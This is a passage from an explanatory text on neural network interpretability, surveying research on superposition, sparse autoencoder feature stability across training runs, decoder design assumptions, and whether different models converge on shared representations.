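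This works as long as few features are active at once. If two non-neighbouring features are both active, the one between them reads 0.62, so it still appears to be present after the subtraction. Superposition is therefore most useful for rare features, and many features in language are rare. A feature about a particular city, for example, is irrelevant to most sentences.

Five directions can't all lie along two axes, so most of the features in this example have to involve both neurons. If the first feature points along the first neuron, that neuron also responds positively to the first feature's two neighbors. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) cites how common such neurons are as a reason to look for features in other directions, and says there is little reason to expect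 the residual stream's features to align with its coordinates.

Polysemantic neurons don't show that the neuron basis is arbitrary. As de Varda and colleagues point out, a neuron can respond to several things and still carry more information about one of them than a random direction would. A network may also represent rare features in superposition while giving common ones their own neurons. A prior that treats all the features in a layer the same way would then be wrong about some of them.

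### Where to start with neurons

In a layer with a neuron-by-neuron nonlinearity, the neurons are a good first guess for the features. They take few bits to name, the nonlinearity rules out most of the alternatives, and rotating the units of image networks makes them less interpretable. But other directions are worth adding where they shorten the description. In a layer as wide as GPT-2's residual stream, specifying an extra direction takes about 6,100 bits. If the direction saves half a bit per activation on average, it shortens the total description after about 12,000 activations.

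Coordinates are a much less reliable guide to features in the residual stream. Their extreme values come largely from the optimiser, and although they are slightly more meaningful than other directions, most features still lie closer to those other directions. Nanda and colleagues found OthelloGPT's board directions in the residual stream, so there was little reason to expect each square to have its own coordinate.

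Some other directions in the stream can be specified in few bits. Each MLP neuron reads from the stream along one direction and writes to it along another, and anyone who has the weights can find either direction from the neuron's number. Picking one of OthelloGPT's 16,384 MLP neurons takes 14 bits, compared with about 4,100 bits for an arbitrary direction in 512 dimensions. If someone rotates the stream and adjusts the weights to match, these directions rotate with it, and the same 14 bits still identify the same neuron. A prior that favours these directions would therefore give equivalent readings of the original and rotated models, which a prior that favours single coordinates can't do.

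## Agreement across training runs, decoders and models

If a preference for natural codes leaves only one reading of a network, researchers working independently should all find it. They can test this by varying the random seed used to train a decoder, the decoder's design, or the network itself. But independent attempts can agree because they share a bias, and two answers that look different may describe the same thing in different terms.

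### The same activations with a different random start

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared autoencoders that saw the same data in the same order and differed only in those weights. Dictionary entries have no fixed order, so they paired the entries of two dictionaries one to one in the way that gave the highest average similarity. They did this once for the directions that detect features and once for the directions that rebuild the activation. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Identical directions have a cosine similarity of 1 and perpendicular ones 0. Among 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest to a given one would reach only about 0.15.)

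Two dictionaries for a layer of Pythia 160M shared 42% of their 32,768 features, while two for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared only 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the features in each still appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. The feature matched to it in another run responded to characters inside longer, often non-English words, and the two directions had a similarity of only 0.10. Training a single autoencoder could therefore miss interpretable features.

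Earlier studies had found more agreement between runs. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training was robust to a change of seed (the number that sets the random start), and Paulo and Belrose mention work on GPT-2 in which different runs shared over 90% of features. Those dictionaries were smaller and used an older design, which penalises the total activity of the entries. Most of Paulo and Belrose's autoencoders used the newer TopK design, which keeps the k most active entries and sets the rest to zero. They found less overlap between runs with TopK than with the older design, even at the same sparsity. Overlap also fell as dictionaries grew larger and rose with longer training.

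Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should measure consistency routinely and can achieve a good deal of it. Their TopK autoencoders for Pythia 160M had an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features. This doesn't contradict the 42%, which is the share of features above a threshold rather than an average. They chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency for each design, which may be why TopK was among the most consistent designs in their tests but among the less consistent in Paulo and Belrose's. In both studies, though, rarely active features were the least reliable. Song and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.51 for the rarest group and 0.96 for the most common.

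They also give a theoretical reason to expect agreement. Suppose every activation is a sum of exactly k dictionary entries, and no two such sums are equal. With enough varied examples, any two dictionaries that reconstruct the data perfectly must then be the same, apart from the order and scale of their entries. For 16 features with three active at a time, there are 560 possible combinations, and the theorem uses 3 × 560² = 940,800 suitable examples. For a dictionary with thousands of entries and dozens active, the number is astronomically large. In practice, much less data can be enough. With 50,000 artificial examples of the 16-feature case, TopK's average similarity to the true features was 0.97, compared with 0.63 for the older design.

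### Real disagreement and relabelling

Artificial data also show to what extent disagreement between runs indicates error. Song and colleagues created data from 80 features and trained dictionaries with 160 entries. The dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true features but only 0.77 to one another, because each run had more entries than it needed and filled the extra ones differently. When the dictionaries had just 80 entries for 800 features, both figures fell, to 0.75 and 0.60. A researcher who sees only the disagreement between runs can't easily tell whether the dictionary is too large or too small.

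In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 entries, on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature had a close match in the other runs. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about a tenth in 5% or fewer. The unstable tenth responded mostly to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. Removing a given number of stable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

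The unstable directions from one run lay in largely the same subspace as those from another. Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data to show how this can happen. They placed 80 features in unrelated directions in a 32-dimensional space and another 20 in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost every time, but an entry for one of the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. Two directions are enough to describe any point in a plane, so with 20 features there are many ways to choose them. The runs agreed much better on the plane than on the directions within it, much as Gaussian data determine a set of variables only up to rotation.

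In GPT-2, the unstable features occupy a region far larger than a plane, equivalent by the study's measure to about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions (the stable features occupy about 620). Agreement on a region that large still leaves most questions about individual features open. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that their experiment shows one cause of instability but doesn't prove that every unstable feature has that cause.

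Curved features offer another source of harmless disagreement. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) points out that an autoencoder can cover a curved shape with many different sets of entries. For example, two runs could cover the weekday circle with arcs that start at different points, and neither would be wrong. If so, a decoder that looks for whole shapes should be more consistent. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) tests one that groups its entries into blocks, so that a block can represent a shape with several dimensions. On artificial data containing 64 line segments and 64 curved shapes, ten runs almost always recovered the segments, spheres, helices and tori with one block each. Other shapes came out differently from run to run, sometimes split across several blocks. Looking for shapes therefore removed some of the disagreement but not all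 of it. (VPD's pieces, which also match only partly between runs, might leave a similar choice.)

### Larger dictionaries and canonical units

Researchers also have to choose how many entries a dictionary has. Some had hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the network's canonical units. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines these as a unique and complete set of features that can't be broken down further.

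One test for completeness moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Of the 1,536 entries in one GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768 entries. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding such entries to the smaller dictionary usually improved its reconstructions, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Adding an entry that did have a close counterpart usually made reconstructions worse, because the dictionary then counted the same information twice.

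Some entries in larger dictionaries resembled several entries in smaller ones. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Describing a blue square takes two entries from a dictionary of six, with one for each colour and each shape, but only one from a dictionary of nine, with one for each combination. A sparsity penalty therefore favours the nine combinations, whereas description length favours them only if some are common enough, as with feature splitting.

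Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second, smaller autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary, which described each direction as a sum of about four parts. The parts for "Einstein" included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. The parts also resembled the entries of ordinary dictionaries of similar size.

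The breakdown explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the "Einstein" entry may contain something that its parts leave out. Still, the experiment shows that the entries of a large dictionary are often not its simplest units. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and use the one that suits the task. They tested only two language models, and don't rule out that another method could find canonical units.

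### Features in untrained networks

Even perfect agreement between runs might come from the text a network reads rather than from anything it has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They had a language model explain a sample of the features, then tested whether each explanation helped it predict where in a text the feature was active. In the larger models, explanations for the random copies scored about as well as those for the trained ones. Scores fell close to chance only in a control where each word received new random numbers every time it appeared.

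The trained and random networks did produce different kinds of features. In the trained networks, features in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, whereas features in the random networks mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Such narrow features are easy to explain correctly, but the explanations describe only the input. Heap and colleagues add that language may be an unusual case because individual words and concepts are already rare. In chess, where a useful concept such as a fork need not be rare, earlier work found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

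Agreement between runs distinguishes trained models from random ones better than explanation scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although explanations of the features could still score highly. The text and architecture were the same, so they alone can't explain the stable features in the trained model. This is good evidence that training produces structure that a given type of autoencoder can find repeatedly, but it doesn't show how much of that structure a different type would find.

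### The geometry that a decoder assumes

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) identifies the assumptions built into each autoencoder design. A dictionary entry represents one concept only if it is active for that concept and inactive otherwise. The encoder's formula limits the regions in which an entry can be active, and so the concepts it can isolate.

In the older design, called a ReLU autoencoder, an entry is active when a weighted sum of the activation's numbers exceeds a threshold, so the region where it is active is everything on one side of a flat boundary. If three concepts lie along a line at distances 1, 2 and 3 from the origin, no single threshold can separate the middle one from both others. The concentric shells in recurrent networks pose the same difficulty because they encode information in distance from the center. TopK entries compete with one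 another, which gives their regions more flexible shapes, but TopK assumes that concepts differ in direction and that each needs the same number of entries.

Hindupur and colleagues confirmed these limits on artificial data. In two dimensions, the ReLU design scored perfectly at isolating a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but no more than 0.5 on one that no straight line could separate. They then placed five clusters of 6 to 126 dimensions in a 128-dimensional space. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variation only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions, so no small k worked for all five.

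Hindupur and colleagues also built a new design, SpaDE, whose entries respond to an activation's distance from learned points. It isolated both kinds of cluster in the first experiment. In a vision model, some of its entries matched whole classes of image perfectly, including a French horn and a petrol pump. But SpaDE assumes that concepts differ in distance, and it can divide one concept into several if it is too sparse. They mostly tested concepts that exclude one another, and don't present SpaDE as the best design for every purpose.

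### Independence over time

Other assumptions concern the order of the words. An ordinary autoencoder handles each token separately, and its training adds up one sparsity penalty per token. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, read this as a Bayesian prior. If z₁ to z_T are the lists of entry strengths at the T tokens of a text, R is the penalty and λ its weight, then minimising the total penalty is the same as maximising

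P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ e^(−λR(z₁)) × e^(−λR(z₂)) × … × e^(−λR(z_T))

Splitting the joint probability into separate factors in this way makes the tokens independent. All the factors also have the same form, so the expected number of active features under the prior is the same at the end of a text as at the beginning.

Language model activations fit neither expectation. Lubana and colleagues found that the number of dimensions they occupy grows steadily through a text, and that the previous 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of the variation in the current activation. Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a part predicted from earlier tokens and a remainder, and looks for sparse features only in the remainder.

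On web text, this method and the best ordinary autoencoder each explained 79% of the variation, yet they described the network quite differently. The predicted part followed slow changes in the activations, with a similarity score of 0.75, while ordinary autoencoders scored about 0.36 and mostly followed fast changes. In stories, the predicted part stayed similar within an event and changed between events. In "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, it grouped the words according to the correct grammar, while the ordinary features matched the misleading first reading.

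Some of this difference comes from the method itself. The predicted part is a weighted average of what came before, so it will change slowly in almost any text. Its attention step could also compute some of the relations between words that we would like to attribute to the network. And a prior of independence doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder's features will be independent, since the data can outweigh it. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that they have replaced one assumption with another, that the new parts are independent over time. Still, the equal scores on web text show that we can't tell from reconstruction accuracy which of these decoders to believe.

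### Simple features take up more of the activation

Most of these methods give more weight to whatever varies most. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) explains why that can mislead, using experiments from 2024. Small networks learned to report two features of an input: an easy one, which a weighted sum of the inputs could compute, and a highly nonlinear one. The networks learned both perfectly, and the last step was equally simple for both. Yet in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variation and the nonlinear one for about 5%.

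This is partly because networks tend to learn easy features first, and the features they learn first take up more of the representation. Teaching the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Another reason is that a nonlinear feature can be encoded in several ways that no linear map converts into one another. For example, networks that compute XOR can draw their intermediate boundaries in different places and discard different information.

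When the networks' representations were compared, a network that had learned both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to one that had learned only the easy feature, and very different from one that had learned only the hard feature. Networks trained on the same hard task didn't look particularly similar to each other. So two networks can look similar because they share a few simple features, or look different while computing the same thing.

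The finding that unstable autoencoder features matter little is less certain when it rests on reconstruction, because a small effect there could just mean that a feature takes up little of the representation. Gerasimov and colleagues' test on the model's predictions is more convincing, but it averages over ordinary text, where a rare computation would have little effect. Lampinen and colleagues point to homomorphic encryption as an extreme case of visible patterns that may reveal almost nothing about a calculation, since it lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them.

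### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known claim about agreement between networks is that different AI models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make this claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* and compare the shared model to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances. Part of their evidence is that vision models and language models agree more with each other about which items are similar as they get larger. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains the idea by treating images and texts as partial views of one underlying world.

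To compare two models, researchers give them matching items, such as pictures and their captions, and make a table for each model of how similar its representations of each pair of items are. If the tables agree, the models count as aligned, even if their activations have different numbers of dimensions. Complete agreement would support a claim about how a network arranges items relative to one another. This is weaker than a claim about the network's code because the comparison, like many methods in neuroscience, ignores rotations and so can't show which directions carry the features.

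Later work examines what the models are supposed to share. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on what the "Platonic" object is. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) criticises earlier tests of whether models agree about close neighbours or about the whole arrangement for using one kind of measure for neighbours and another, more dependent on exact geometry, for the whole. A difference between the results could therefore come from the scale or from the kind of measure.

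Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that models trained on text, images, sound and brain recordings share a good deal of structure, but reject the conclusion that this structure reflects a fundamental level of reality. The shared structure might instead come from the algorithms that produce the representations, from the way human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth. People wrote the texts and took the photographs, so a language model and a vision model have both learned from what people notice. Tests with random networks can help assess the first explanation but not the other two. Advocates of natural latents would also expect separate models to share concepts, but their theorems hold only if the world itself has the right structure, and a common human source could produce the same agreement.

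### Translating between models without matched examples

If two models arrange things alike, it should be possible to translate between them without being told which items correspond. The 2025 method vec2vec attempts this for text embeddings, the lists of numbers with which models summarise whole passages. It starts with one collection of embeddings from each model, with no passage known to be in both. It then trains the following steps together:

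- A small network for each model converts its embeddings into a shared space.
- Another small network for each model converts points in the shared space back into that model's embeddings.
- A further network tries to tell translated embeddings from real ones, and the translator learns to fool it.
- The translator also learns to return an embedding to its starting point after a round trip, and to keep similar passages similar.

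The first two steps make translation possible, and the last two make up for the lack of a dictionary. A translator can fool the judge and recover the original after a round trip yet still be wrong, because of the hidden symmetries that also affect translation between collections of images. Keeping similar passages similar rules out most of these symmetries, but not reflections, which preserve every distance. Success therefore also requires a collection asymmetric enough to look different when reflected. The two collections must cover similar subjects too, or the translator will force one distribution into the shape of the other. The theory of translating whale communication relies on much the same conditions.

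Correctly translating embeddings between two models would show that the models arrange passages similarly, but it would not reveal what either model's variables mean, because the coordinates of the shared space are also unlabelled numbers.

Matching across kinds of data is harder, but a simple version can require little information. Ramidi and Scharp describe work by Schnaus and colleagues, who had a vision model's table of similarities between categories and a language model's table for the same categories, without knowing which categories corresponded. They looked for the matching that made the two tables agree best. Ten categories have 10!, or about 3.6 million, possible matchings, so identifying the right one takes about 22 bits, and each table contains 45 similarities. Checking every matching gave up to 100% accuracy. A larger test, which classified images with no labelled examples,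 reached 51.1%, against 10% for guessing.

Ten everyday categories are a favourable case for matching, since a cat is obviously more like a dog than a lorry. Even so, the matching couldn't have succeeded this often if the two models arranged the categories in unrelated ways. The similarity between their arrangements could still have a shared human origin.

### Testing whether two networks share an interpretation

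Similar activations don't guarantee similar computations, so *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) tests more directly whether networks share an algorithm. Sun and Toneva call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their test doesn't require specifying the algorithm.

To compare networks A and B, they first make variants of A by altering parts that don't affect how it does the task. These variants should share A's interpretation. They then ask whether one variant of A is closer to another variant of A than to a variant of B, using a measure of how well a linear map converts one set of activations into the other. If A and B have the same interpretation, B's variants are just further implementations of it, and the answer should be yes about half the time. They repeat this starting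 from B. If s is the sum of the two proportions of yes answers, the score is

congruity = 1 − |s − 1|

If both proportions are one half, s is 1 and the congruity is 1. If each network is always closer to its own variants, s is 2 and the congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva checked the test on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four that sort the list and two that count, and produced 100 networks for each, with different architectures and weights. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms but 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also reflected how closely two algorithms were related.

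They then compared language models that complete sentences with the right person's name, as in the example about Juana and Kristi. Earlier researchers had found one circuit for this in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between them. If the test is right, an interpretation of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters could also apply to one with 2.8 billion.

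GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in their architecture and training data, so the low score between them might not be due to their algorithms. The list-checking networks are better evidence, because Sun and Toneva varied the architecture while keeping the algorithm fixed. However, those networks were artificial, and the test depends on knowing which parts of a network can safely change. Lampinen and colleagues also found that networks trained on the same hard task looked different from each other, so a linear comparison could mistake different codes for different algorithms.

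A high score would let researchers apply an interpretation of one network to another, but it wouldn't show that the interpretation is correct. The small XOR network had 45,543 readings that all passed, and an identical copy would have the same ones.
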